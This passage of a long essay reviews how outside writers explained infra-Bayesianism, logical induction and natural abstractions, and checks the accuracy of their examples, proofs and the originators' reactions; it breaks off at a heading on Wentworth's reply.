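Between the February posts and the April one, John Wentworth's *$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023) offered a prize for a better explanation of infra-Bayesianism. He guessed that an infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian who models the world as containing an adversary, and that the whole theory is a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, in needlessly abstract notation. He wanted the main definitions and results translated into game terms, with nearly all the measure theory left out. An explanation of where the translation fails could also win money.

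Entrants had until the end of April to post their explanations on LessWrong, and Wentworth would divide the money by his "highly-subjective judgement". He also entered his own three-paragraph sample as a baseline, and would pay nobody if no entry added anything to it. In the comments, other people pledged $200, $500, $200 and $80, which brought the pool to $1,480. Someone who had looked closely at the theory later told one of these donors that it might not be very insightful. The donor left the money in but now expected to be disappointed.

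The guess holds for the choice of a policy under a single hypothesis, where maximin already pits the agent against Murphy. The set of environments is convex because Murphy can randomise between any two of them. The guess also holds with a prior over hypotheses, because one can add a random draw at the start that decides which law binds Murphy. The off-branch value also fits, as the part of a strategy's payoff that comes from branches the players didn't reach.

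"Ordinary Bayesian" is the weaker half of the guess. Suppose the agent has to guess a bit that Murphy chooses, and neither sees the other's choice. An agent that flips a private coin is right half the time whatever Murphy does, and Murphy's best strategy is also to flip a fair coin. A Bayesian who expects a fair coin has no reason to randomise, because always guessing 1 is also right half the time, but in the worst case that policy is never right. An infra-Bayesian agent with a private coin would use it. In the 2020 posts the agent had no such coin, and Murphy responded to its fixed policy and could make every guess wrong. A translation therefore also has to specify who moves first and what stays hidden.

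The guess leaves out learning almost completely. Game theory can describe the best play against Murphy once the rules are known, but Kosoy's regret bounds are for an agent that has to discover which law binds Murphy while it plays. She and Appel later took this much further. *New paper infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory* (2025) announced an adaptation of the most general known theory of regret bounds for ordinary learners to infra-Bayesian ones, with bounds that are not quite as tight. It also partly answered Matolcsi's complaint about the lack of results.

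A commenter on *$500 Bounty/Contest* reported that Kosoy had once said in person that the game-theoretic view "indeed basically works", and that she had a result on the equivalence. This report is second-hand, so it isn't an endorsement, but it is consistent with what one of the originators told Filan's listeners in 2021 about equilibrium strategies against Murphy.

### The winning explanation

Wentworth gave his decision on 9 May. No entry had done exactly what he asked. He paid 75 percent of the money ($1,110) to Matolcsi for *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* (2023), a shortened version of the February post on guarantees. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, and the only introduction with a significantly different framing from the original. He held back the rest because Matolcsi hadn't tied the ideas to the mathematics.

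Wentworth, who read the explanation but didn't originate the theory, wrote that he now had a decent intuitive idea of what the theory does. His comment is good evidence that the explanation was clear, but he couldn't confirm that it was accurate.

The explanation does well on the first checkpoint, the prior over hypotheses. Matolcsi's agent considers many laws and wants low regret under each, which makes clear that it doesn't have just one enormous set. Matolcsi doesn't give the laws probabilities, but this makes little difference for a patient agent, because he had proved in February that the average regret, weighted by any prior that gives every hypothesis some probability, goes to zero exactly when the regret under each hypothesis does.

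Matolcsi's account of learning gets one step wrong. He says that an agent that starts by guessing bits at random, and sometimes succeeds, "can rule out" the hypothesis that Murphy is unconstrained. But an unconstrained Murphy could allow a few correct guesses, and Matolcsi warns a little later that Murphy might do so as part of a long plot. The hypothesis doesn't influence the agent's choice of policy only because every policy has the same worst case under it, as with the gambler's meteor.

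Matolcsi doesn't mention the off-branch value. The omission is fair because the agent picks a whole policy at the start and Matolcsi gives no infra-Bayesian rule for revising beliefs. But readers won't learn that such a rule exists or why it involves utility.

His version of the Nirvana trick is correct. He measures losses instead of rewards, and adds a law that wipes out all the agent's losses if Murphy leaves the box empty and the agent takes only that box. Murphy will avoid this, so an agent that takes one box finds it full. He needs no such law for the opposite case, where the box is full and the agent takes both, because that is never the worst case. He marked this section as "lower confidence". One commenter asked why wiping out losses was any less contrived than infinite reward.

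His main example is a guarantee that readers can check without formulas. If every fourth digit of a sequence is 0 and the agent has low regret under the law that states this, it must get at least a quarter of the digits right in the long run. If it did worse on some sequence that obeys the law, Murphy could choose that sequence, and the agent would fall short of the policy of guessing 0 at every fourth digit. But the agent may still miss every fourth digit. On the square-free sequence, for example, it could guess 1 every time and be right about 61 percent of the time.

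Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this. A commenter, evidently Kosoy, said one reason not to ask for more is that guessing those digits wrongly might make other digits easier to guess. She also called it unfair to say that physicalism had produced no results, since her original article contains some theorems. She did not object to anything in his account of laws and Murphy. As with her replies to Byrnes in 2021, this is better evidence that the account is accurate than no reply would have been, but it is not an endorsement.

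Matolcsi conceded that he had been somewhat unfair. He said complex analysis has beautiful theorems about its own objects, but mathematicians took it up because it also settled questions people already had, such as how the prime numbers are distributed. He thought infra-Bayesianism had many results about its own objects but had settled very few existing questions, and that readers believed it had settled more. A group of young researchers, for example, had once written to ask him whether it could already combine competing scientific theories in a single model.

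Kosoy answered that where the line falls depends on the original problem. Hers is to find a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and a theorem about bandits is a small step towards it. In her view, a strong enough regret bound would be evidence that an algorithm was close to general intelligence. Both positions are reasonable, but Matolcsi's distinction is more useful to a newcomer who wants to know what the theory can do today.

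A reading group complained that he had made no attempt to explain convexity. He replied by quoting the paragraph in his post that explains it. In it, he had written that the worst distribution Murphy can choose from a set is exactly as bad as the worst mixture of the set's members, so one may as well include the mixtures from the start.

### Lorxus and the set that has no size

On 1 August, a writer who posts as Lorxus published *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a 28-page document of about 12,000 words. Lorxus described it as a first draft that might have served as a minimal entry for Wentworth's prize, which had closed three months earlier. Unlike Matolcsi's explanation, it kept the mathematics. Lorxus replaced much of the notation of the 2020 posts and added a dictionary between the old and new notation. Readers needed to know some decision theory, topology, linear algebra and measure theory.

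This left some of the people who most wanted help unable to follow. One commenter, who couldn't understand the original or Lorxus's explanation, offered a summary in which the agent keeps a convex set of distributions, discards any that prove impossible, and judges each choice by its lowest expected value across the rest. The commenter suspected the summary was wrong but couldn't tell why. It is wrong because it leaves out the prior over hypotheses and the off-branch value.

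The same discussion has a good short explanation of what a set of probabilities means for a bettor. A person might bet on rain tomorrow at 9 to 1 and against rain at 1 to 3, but refuse both sides at any odds in between. The first bet breaks even if the probability of rain is 10 percent, and the second if it is 25 percent, so the person's beliefs are the interval from 10 to 25 percent. When another reader asked for an explanation in very plain words, someone, apparently Lorxus, replied that this might no longer make sense because the foundations had changed so much.

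Lorxus had told readers that they were ready if they knew why "no reasonable σ-algebra can encompass the full power set". A σ-algebra is a collection of subsets to which one can try to assign sizes, and the power set is the collection of all subsets. A commenter correctly objected that the power set is itself a σ-algebra. The actual problem is that there is no sensible way to assign a size, or measure, to every subset of an interval.

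The reply's attempted proof of this used the numbers between 0 and 1. It put two numbers in the same group if they differ by a rational number, such as 1/3 or 2/7. All the groups look alike, so they should have the same measure. According to the reply, if that measure is zero, the whole interval has measure zero, and if it is positive, the interval has measure far greater than 1.

This doesn't work. The rule for adding up measures, called countable additivity, applies only to collections that one can list as first, second, third and so on. Each group here is countable, but there are uncountably many groups, so the rule doesn't apply when adding up their measures. Every group has measure zero, as every single point does, and there is no contradiction.

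The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Vitali started his construction from the same groups. It uses the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and addition wraps round from 1 to 0.

1. Choose exactly one number from each group, and call the set of chosen numbers V. This requires the axiom of choice.
2. For every rational number q from 0 up to 1, shift the whole of V along by q. There are only countably many of these shifted copies.
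3. No two copies overlap. If v + q and w + r were the same number, v and w would differ by a rational, so they would come from the same group. Only one number was chosen from each group, so v and w are equal, and so are q and r.
4. The copies cover everything, because each number differs from its group's chosen member by a rational.
5. Shifting a set shouldn't change its measure, so all the copies have the same measure as V. Countable additivity now applies. If V has measure zero, the total is zero, and if V has positive measure, the total is infinite. The total should be 1, so V can't have a measure.

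The reply also listed only two requirements, countable additivity and a total of 1, which don't produce a contradiction on their own. Giving measure 1 to every set that contains 0.5 and measure 0 to every other set meets both requirements for all subsets. The proof also needs the requirement that shifting a set leaves its measure unchanged.

Lorxus almost certainly made the error. The comment defends Lorxus's own phrase, and its writer answered the next objection with an apology and a promise to "fix the OP". A reader had asked why the family of groups was countable. The writer agreed that it was uncountable, and the comment now describes it that way. The argument still fails, because additivity does not hold for an uncountable family.

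The reader then suggested grouping numbers that differ by an irrational number instead. This doesn't sort the numbers into groups, because 0.25 and 0.5 both differ from the square root of 0.5 by an irrational number, so all three would belong together, yet 0.25 and 0.5 differ from each other by a rational number. The answer was that this "also works", and that the writer had probably been mixing up two versions of the proof. The reader was right to picture countably many sets that are each uncountable, as Vitali's copies are.

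The mistake concerns a prerequisite and doesn't affect infra-Bayesianism, but anyone who used the comment to test their readiness would have learned a false proof that two people had publicly agreed on. Another reader reported a small error in the document's definition of Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is known to have endorsed or corrected the document.

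For readers who found it too hard, Lorxus recommended a companion piece, *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, posted by the user CarolusRenniusVitellius on 20 September. The recommendation came from another explainer, so it is weak evidence that the piece is accurate. The piece has 16 points and no comments on LessWrong.

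## The introduction that replaced the original, 2024 to 2026

Kosoy and Appel now open the 2020 introduction to infra-Bayesianism with a note sending newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead. No other explainer of these theories is known to have received such a strong public endorsement from the originators.

The note is undated, but stored copies of Kosoy and Appel's post show that they added it between 2 May 2024 and 9 May 2026. They almost certainly did so after 1 May 2025, when Gelb published her first part.

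Kosoy and Appel say their sequence was replaced because it uses obsolete notation and is "not optimized for pedagogy". They have not withdrawn the mathematics, and they say some of it is not covered elsewhere. They also don't vouch for everything Gelb wrote.

Gelb counts as an outside explainer because she didn't create the theory, but she worked very close to the people who did. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first of her five parts, she says that MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, commissioned the work and that she continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. She thanks Kosoy for comments and for the mathematical examples. Both originators discussed the third part with her, and Kosoy gave feedback on drafts of the last. She mentions no formal mentoring in the acknowledgements.

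The endorsement therefore came from people with a stake in the work. It still carries some weight, because Kosoy and Appel told readers to skip a text they had spent five months on. But Gelb's success doesn't show that a stranger could have learned the theory from the 2020 posts, since she could ask the originators anything.

### Ordinary learning first

Gelb begins with an agent that watches coin flips. It assumes that every flip has the same unknown chance of heads and that all values of that chance are equally likely. After N flips with h heads, it estimates the probability of heads on the next flip as (h + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

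Suppose the coin actually produces 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, doubling each time. After the 8 tails, the agent has seen 5 heads and 10 tails, so it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 65 percent, but the next 16 flips are all heads. It then gives heads a probability of two thirds, just before 32 tails. The agent keeps making this error however much data it sees. A false assumption does lasting harm only in some environments, though. If the coin alternated between heads and tails, the agent's assumption would also be false, but its estimate would settle near 50 percent, a tolerable approximation.

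In her second example, a powerful predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob. Each question is equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Bob can decline to bet, or he can bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Whatever Bob believes about how Omega chooses, he must give one of the two answers a probability of at least 50 percent, so betting on that answer looks worth at least 5 cents on average.

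But Omega can predict the true answers and Bob's bets, and it always asks a question Bob will get wrong if there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Gelb calls this a guaranteed loss, although Bob can win any single round and is sure to lose only in the long run.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question. Each bet has a negative expected payoff in the worst case, so she declines and loses nothing. The result depends on Omega being able to foresee her answers. If Ingrid could answer by flipping a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time and gain 5 cents a round on average. Gelb, like Kosoy and Appel, treats random number generators as part of the environment, so a predictor might be able to read them.

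Ingrid has one set of distributions and no prior over several sets. A reader who stopped here could easily conclude, as some of Larsen's readers did, that infra-Bayesian agents always plan for the worst imaginable world. Gelb corrects that impression two parts later.

Part two covers ordinary reinforcement learning without any infra-Bayesianism, so Gelb can introduce most of the new concepts in part three as replacements for ones the reader has just learned.

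| Ordinary theory | Gelb's replacement | Name or form in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability distribution | Credal set | Crisp infradistribution |
| Environment | Causal law | Belief function |
| Prior over environments | Prior over laws | Mixture of belief functions |
| Expected loss | Largest expected loss in the set | Lowest expected utility in the set |

Gelb illustrates credal sets with an urn of 100 red and black balls, which she takes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Someone who knows only that at most 25 are red can put the probability of red anywhere from 0 to 0.25. Suppose that person must bet on a colour and loses 1 if wrong. The worst-case expected loss is 1 for a bet on red, when no ball is red, and 0.25 for a bet on black, when 25 balls are red.

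The regret of a policy under a law is its worst-case loss minus the smallest worst-case loss any policy can achieve. Betting on red therefore has a regret of 0.75.

Part three ends with a theorem about learning. It concerns an agent whose prior gives some probability to every law on a list, which may be infinite. If some way of acting brings the regret under each law down to zero as the agent becomes more patient, then minimising the average worst-case loss, weighted by the prior, will too. Matolcsi had proved a related result in 2023.

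### When the chances themselves are uncertain

Part four extends Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard models in reinforcement learning. In an MDP, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. In Gelb's "supra-MDPs", they determine a credal set of probabilities instead.

For example, suppose a delivery robot slips 10 percent of the time on a dry road and 30 percent on an icy one. An ordinary model needs separate states for the two surfaces. A coarser model can have one state, "road", in which the chance of slipping is anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. A route that works well whatever the chance is at each step will also work well in the detailed model. The robot loses some performance by preparing for ice that may not be there, but it has fewer states to learn.

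*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also includes an algorithm for finding the best policy when the number of steps is limited. When there is no limit but later losses count for less, Gelb shows that at least one best policy always responds to a given state in the same way. She also connects these models to stochastic games, in which players' choices affect how the state changes. This connection makes precise part of Wentworth's guess that the theory describes a game against Murphy.

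### A letter about termites

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) comes last and covers problems with predictors. For these, Gelb needs one more concept, a "contribution", which is like a probability distribution except that its total can be less than 1. She interprets the missing probability as the probability of a contradiction, such as an agent refusing to pay when a perfect predictor has predicted that it will.

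Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, which Murphy tries to maximize, so contradictions don't help Murphy. Contradictions serve the same purpose as the infinite reward in the 2020 Nirvana trick, and Gelb can keep all losses between 0 and 1.

Her best example is a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do on receiving a letter. The letter states that exactly one of these things is true:

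- there are no termites, and the owner will pay the blackmailer $1,000;
- there are termites, and the owner won't pay.

The blackmailer sends the letter only if it is truthful. An owner who would pay therefore gets it whenever there are no termites, which is 99 percent of the time, while an owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites. Paying doesn't change whether there are termites. The average cost is $990 + $10,000 = $10,990 for an owner who would pay and $10,000 for one who would refuse.

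Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites. Causal decision theory correctly recommends refusing, but it also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is wrong by the same standard.

In Gelb's model, Murphy picks the prediction and the process stops if the owner contradicts it. Converting her losses back into dollars gives these expected costs:

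| Owner's policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Suppose the owner would pay but the predictor expects a refusal. With probability 99 percent there are no termites and no letter, so the cost is zero. With probability 1 percent there are termites and a letter arrives. The owner then pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this case is left out of the calculation. Murphy does better with the correct prediction, which costs the owner $10,990.

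If the owner would refuse but the predictor expects payment, the 99 percent of cases with a letter drop out of the calculation. That leaves the 1 percent with termites and no letter, for an expected cost of $10,000. The expected cost is the same if the predictor correctly expects refusal. Refusing has a better worst case than paying, so the infra-Bayesian owner refuses.

### Catching a wrong prediction gradually

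Gelb also returns to the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, which Larsen had worked through. The best policy is to take one box if the million-dollar box is full and both if it is empty. Without noise, this policy scores no higher in her model than always taking both, as was also true in Larsen's.

Kosoy and Larsen had solved this by adding noise. In Larsen's version, even a small chance of exposing a wrong prediction brings a chance of infinite reward, so Murphy has to avoid wrong predictions from the start. Gelb's contradictions are weaker. If a predictor that expects the agent to take both boxes fills the million-dollar box by mistake 1 percent of the time, Murphy loses only 1 percent of the remaining probability with each wrong prediction.

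Gelb measures losses on a scale where 0 means receiving $1,001,000 and 1 means receiving nothing. In a single round, the best policy and always taking both boxes have the same worst-case loss, about 0.989. The best policy does much better only when the agent plays many rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, Murphy's best plan against it is to make wrong predictions in about 100 rounds and correct ones in the rest. This gives an average loss of about 0.037, compared with 0.989 for always taking both boxes.

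Without noise, the problem fails pseudocausality. Under Gelb's definition, any policy that matches a best policy in every situation that can actually arise under it must also be a best policy. Always taking both boxes violates this condition. An agent following that policy never finds the box full, and it acts as the best policy would when the box is empty, yet it earns only $1,000.

Gelb's version of pseudocausality is weaker than the originators', which forbids any dependence on behaviour in situations with zero probability. Gelb's version allows such dependence if it never makes a policy worse than the best one.

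Gelb then proves that when a problem meets her condition, an agent that plays against Murphy often enough does as well as possible in the real problem. Murphy can make the best policy underperform only by choosing a prediction that the policy has some chance of contradicting. Each round in which Murphy does this removes at least a fixed share of the remaining probability, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

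### Compared with the 2020 posts

Gelb's explanations are about as long as the originators', going by the reading times on LessWrong's topic page. Her five main posts take 79 minutes, and the first three by Kosoy and Appel take 82. The proofs, which both sequences put in separate posts, take 24 minutes in Gelb's sequence and 153 in the 2020 one. Gelb had less to prove because she mostly stayed with credal sets and, in the last part, with finite sets of outcomes.

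Gelb's introduction almost reverses the order of the original. Kosoy and Appel introduced Murphy, the Nirvana trick, updating, sa-measures and belief functions in their opening post and left learning theory until the end of the third. Gelb starts with learning and leaves predictors until the end. Her order suits people who know some machine learning and wonder why they should want a new theory, but readers interested in Newcomb's problem have to read four parts before reaching it.

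Gelb's sequence still requires some university mathematics. She explains closed and convex sets with intervals and pictures, but part three also uses several topologies, which define what it means for policies or infinite histories to be close to each other. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (2025) opens with a proof that relies on Tychonoff's theorem, which students usually meet in a first topology course. Readers without this background can follow the examples but can't check the theorems.

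Gelb's main omission is updating. Her agent picks a complete policy at the start, so nothing in her account is wrong, but readers don't learn about the off-branch value.

The contributions in part five don't supply it either. Subtracting losses from 1 to get rewards turns a contribution into one of the 2020 pairs (m, b), where the constant b is the missing probability. This means b and the total of m always add up to 1. After the coin showed heads in the 2020 game, REVERSE HEADS had a total of 0.5 and a constant of 0.25, which add up to 0.75, so no contribution can represent that pair.

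### Corrections in the comments

The first commenter on part one called it the "Best explanation of this I've seen". The next challenged Gelb's claim that an agent can't specify a hypothesis that is harder to compute than the agent itself.

The reader imagined an unknown function that assigns a number to every network of points. The function is either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner can find out which function it is by asking about a network in which every point is connected to every other, because the first function gives the number of points and the second gives 1.

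A respondent agreed but called this "mostly immaterial", because outside contrived examples people rarely find a set of hypotheses that is practical to learn from but includes some that are too hard to evaluate. The reply is convincing about real agents, but Gelb's sentence is still too strong, because an agent can describe a function that it can't compute.

In a comment on part three, a reader pointed out a technical mistake. Gelb had described the policies as a subset of the complete lists of instructions, but each policy corresponds to a group of lists. This is because Gelb's policies contain no instructions for situations that the agent's own actions have ruled out, so lists that differ only in those situations are the same policy. The reply began "You're absolutely right", but the post still has the original wording. The mistake does not affect the later proofs, which need the set of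 policies to be compact, because the set is still compact when the lists are grouped correctly. An objection to Gelb's definition of an open set turned out to be wrong, and the person who made it found a counterexample.

Someone else asked why an agent would assign probabilities to laws when each law exists because the agent can't assign probabilities to everything. The answer, evidently Kosoy's, is the clearest defence of the prior in any of these discussions. The true environment is too complicated to be on the agent's list, but the list probably includes a law that describes part of it correctly. One could start with an ideal prior that nobody can compute, replace each hypothesis with a simpler law that leaves out the difficult details, and carry the probabilities over to the laws.

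Kosoy also pointed out that the prior lets the agent take longer to learn complicated laws. If the average regret is at most 0.01, the regret under a law with prior probability 0.1 is at most 0.1, but under a law with prior probability 0.02 it could be 0.5. She added that her papers avoid the issue by proving bounds that hold for every law in a class.

In the discussion of part five, a commenter noticed that contributions closely resemble the weighted probability measures in earlier work by Halpern and Leung, and suggested that Halpern and Leung's decision rule might be the same as Gelb's. The person who replied, almost certainly Kosoy, referred to "our decision rule" and explained that Halpern and Leung minimise the worst regret in any single environment, whereas infra-Bayesian agents minimise the worst loss.

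The two rules can disagree even without weights. Suppose a cautious action loses 0.5 in both of two environments, and a bold one loses 0 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The cautious action has the smaller worst loss. But it does 0.5 worse than the bold action in the first environment, while the bold action does only 0.1 worse in the second, so someone who minimises regret chooses the bold one. Kosoy objected that the regret rule works badly for agents that have to learn.

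Gelb's formulas for the ordinary Newcomb's problem contain a slip that neither comment mentions. To start a new round after the agent takes one box, she should have used the state in which it has received $1,000,000, but she wrote $1,001,000, an amount that nobody can receive in her model. Taken literally, the formula doesn't specify what happens then, but her general rule a few paragraphs earlier makes the intention clear.

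### How much of it is new

Most of the sequence is exposition. Gelb traces several propositions in part three to Kosoy and Appel's 2020 post on decision theory, and she presents the regret bounds in part four as already known. She doesn't claim to have discovered the theorem on pseudocausality. Kosoy had told a reader in 2023 that infra-Bayesian agents provably learn to do well in repeated games of this kind. Gelb gives newcomers a full statement with a short proof, and works through problems that earlier explainers hadn't, such as the termite letter.

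Gelb also drew on the originators' own teaching. Kosoy posted video lectures on her wider research programme on 27 October 2024, and Gelb credits the one on Newcomb-type problems with helping her write part five. An online course in learning theory followed, and its announcement on 20 January 2025 drew 33 comments on LessWrong. The lectures can show how an expert thinks about a problem, but Gelb's text better suits readers who want to check formulas, which is harder to do in a video. No comment on the lectures' LessWrong post attempts to check one.

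The originators now recommend something other than the "living textbook" that Appel was writing, but they have kept asking for help with exposition. When they announced their paper on regret bounds, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, in April 2025, they invited feedback on their explanations and told readers who didn't need the examples to stop at page 11.

No new standalone introduction from 2026 is known, but a paper from that May contains a short one. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, which handles simple problems with finitely many outcomes. The fifteen authors, who do not include Kosoy or Appel, worked through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

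Their background section gives the update rule that Gelb left out. Let L be 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and let g be the utility of each outcome. The agent replaces each pair (m, b) with

(m restricted to L, b + m((1 − L)g)),

and then rescales the whole set. The added term is the off-branch value.

The paper also shows how a computer can handle a set with infinitely many members. The worst case always occurs at a corner of the set, so the program stores only the corners, and an update never creates new corners.

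Aryal and colleagues cite Gelb when explaining why agents need such a theory. For the pairs, the update rule and the argument about which points matter, they rely on the 2020 posts that Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend to beginners.

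## Outside accounts of logical induction, natural abstractions and condensation

The originators of infra-Bayesianism and factored sets seldom said in public whether an outside account was right. Logical induction, natural abstractions and condensation have had fewer outside accounts, but their originators said more clearly whether some of those accounts were right.

### A market in mathematical claims

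Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published logical induction in 2016. It deals with uncertainty due to not having done a calculation. For example, someone can know what "the 173,498th digit of pi" means without knowing whether that digit is even. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here because it assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of its beliefs at once.

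In logical induction, the reasoner runs a market. It sets a price between $0 and $1 for each mathematical sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true, so the price works like a probability. The traders are computer programs that look for prices that are too high or too low. Each day a "deductive process", such as a program that lists longer and longer proofs, reveals more true sentences.

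The logical induction criterion is the theory's standard for good prices. Prices meet it if the market can't be exploited by any trader whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. In each world that is still possible, the value of a trader's holdings is the payout from its shares minus what it has spent. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, across all days and all worlds still possible on each day, is bounded below but not above.

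LessWrong's topic page *Logical Induction* lists two long guides, Mark Xu's *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* (June 2021) and Alex Flint's *Logical induction for software engineers* (December 2022). Flint had given a talk on the subject in April 2021. The announcement, *Alex Flint on “A software engineer’s perspective on logical induction”*, quotes him calling the talk "My attempt to understand and re-explain logical induction". Somebody tried to record the talk but failed to capture the sound.

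### Two versions of the criterion

Xu defined exploitation correctly. In his example, a trader pays 50 cents every day for a share in a sentence that the deductive process will prove ten days later. It never has more than $5 at stake. After 30 days it has spent $15 on 30 shares, and 20 of them have paid out, so its holdings are worth at least $5 and at most $15. Both bounds rise by 50 cents a day.

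Flint described the same test as two lines on a graph, one for the highest possible value of the holdings and one for the lowest. He first wrote, correctly, that a trader exploits the market if the top line rises without limit and the bottom line doesn't fall without limit. But he then required the bottom line to reach a bound, and wrote that a trader doesn't exploit the market if both lines "keep growing unboundedly". Taken literally, this would mean that Xu's trader doesn't exploit the market, even though its profits are risk-free. Flint presumably meant a bottom line that grows more and more negative.

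Flint also mixed up the signs in his worked example. A trader buys six shares in "the sky is blue" for $4.20, so it can lose $4.20 or gain $1.80, but Flint gave $4.20 as the minimum and −$1.80 as the maximum. In the next step, he correctly says that after the trader buys another 3.5 shares for $3, it can lose $7.20 or gain $2.30.

The two guides differ more seriously over which worlds are still possible. Xu explained that one has to know something about numbers to see that a world where a digit of pi is both even and odd is inconsistent. If the digit is both even and not even, a program can detect the contradiction from the form of the sentences alone. The criterion rules out only worlds with the second kind of contradiction, called propositional. Flint wrote that the worlds must be "logically consistent" with the observations, which would rule out both kinds. No program can always check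 for logical consistency, and requiring it changes which traders count as exploiting the market. Flint's own code uses only the propositional rules.

Xu's guide is therefore the better source for the definition, but Flint's numbers and graphs probably make it easier to picture if readers ignore the two slips.

### Proofs turned into trades and code

Xu replaced the proof of each of the theory's main results with a short description of a trader who would get rich if the result were false. This makes the results easy to remember, but he got two of the trades backwards. Suppose exactly one of two sentences is true and their prices add up to more than $1. A trader should sell both, but Xu had it buy both, which at prices of 60 and 50 cents means paying $1.10 for a guaranteed $1.

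Similarly, Xu's trader buys high and sells low when a price never settles, which is the wrong way round. A reader quoted that sentence and asked how the trader could know when the price was about to turn. Someone gave the good answer that a program can have the middle price written into it and wait for the price to cross it, but neither of them mentioned the error. Another reader did catch a reversal in the passage on statements that nobody can prove or refute, and Xu's text now matches that reader's correction.

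Flint wrote a working Python version of the algorithm that sets the prices. It has three parts:

1. To defeat one trader, the program searches through possible lists of prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain almost nothing. The trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, and a result called Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that such a list exists. The gain allowed halves each day, so the total over all time stays finite.
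2. To defeat several traders, the program merges them into one. It first gives each trader a budget, because otherwise a foolish trader's losses could hide a clever one's gains.
3. To defeat every trader, the program adds one more to the merger each day.

Readers can run these steps and inspect the results. Flint warned that the search time grows at least triply exponentially with the number of sentences. He tested the code on a few traders he chose himself, because running through all possible programs would have made testing impossible.

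One commenter, almost certainly Garrabrant since Flint replied "Thanks Scott", wrote that Flint's post was "(for the most part) accurate" and showed understanding of the theory. This is a clear endorsement and, unlike Kosoy and Appel's note recommending Gelb, is specifically about accuracy. But the commenter didn't say what was inaccurate, and the post still has the mixed-up signs.

None of the paper's five authors appears to have commented on Xu's guide, but it led to a more advanced discussion. A reader was troubled by Appel's result that a reasoner using a logical inductor's final prices from the first day would fail the criterion, even though every logical inductor's prices eventually settle. Someone who had worked on this with Sam Eisenstat replied and described a weaker criterion that fixed prices can meet. As far as they remembered, the two criteria select the same algorithms if an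 algorithm has to work for every deductive process. They thought the 2016 paper was wrong to define the criterion for one process at a time, as Xu's guide also does.

### The telephone theorem restated

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many minds, human and artificial, form roughly the same concepts because the structure of the world makes some summaries of it more useful than others. People watching a gear turn, for example, keep track of its speed and ignore the movements of its atoms. Wentworth developed the idea over several years in many short posts, usually with proof sketches instead of proofs.

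In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. Jenner wrote most of it and broke the natural abstraction hypothesis into smaller claims, while Chan and Lang each wrote out a full proof of one of Wentworth's theorems. The theorems had been public for about a year and a half, but nobody had formalised them. Wentworth discussed the work with all three and commented on early drafts.

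Chan proved the telephone theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₁ be the original message and M₂, M₃ and so on be the later versions, each depending on earlier ones only through the version just before it. The information that Mₙ carries about M₁ can never increase along the line, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has almost levelled off, Mₙ reveals almost nothing about M₁ that the next version doesn't also reveal. The two versions therefore support nearly the same conclusions about M₁:

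P(M₁ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁), with the difference shrinking towards zero.

In Wentworth's statement, some function fₙ of Mₙ carries all the surviving information, and fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) "with probability 1 in the limit". He explained only in an appendix that fₙ(Mₙ) is the conditional distribution P(M₁ | Mₙ). In the companion to their post, which opens with *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that omitting this from the statement makes it easier to assume that fₙ(Mₙ) is small or easy to interpret.

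The theorem doesn't guarantee either. Wentworth had cited it as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". But the theorem also covers a line of players who repeat the message perfectly, in which case the summary contains the whole message.

The three writers also warned against thinking that neighbouring summaries eventually become exactly equal, a mistake they expected mainly from people who had only read a short account of the theorem elsewhere. Suppose the message is a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first player passes it on wrongly 1 percent of the time, the second 0.1 percent, the third 0.01 percent, and so on. The chance that successive listeners hear the original bit falls from 99 percent to 98.902, 98.892 and 98.891 percent. It keeps falling, so no two neighbouring summaries are ever equal, but most of the information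 survives however long the line is. Wentworth's original post had a section on this point, but his later summary of the theorem left it out.

### Wentworth's reply

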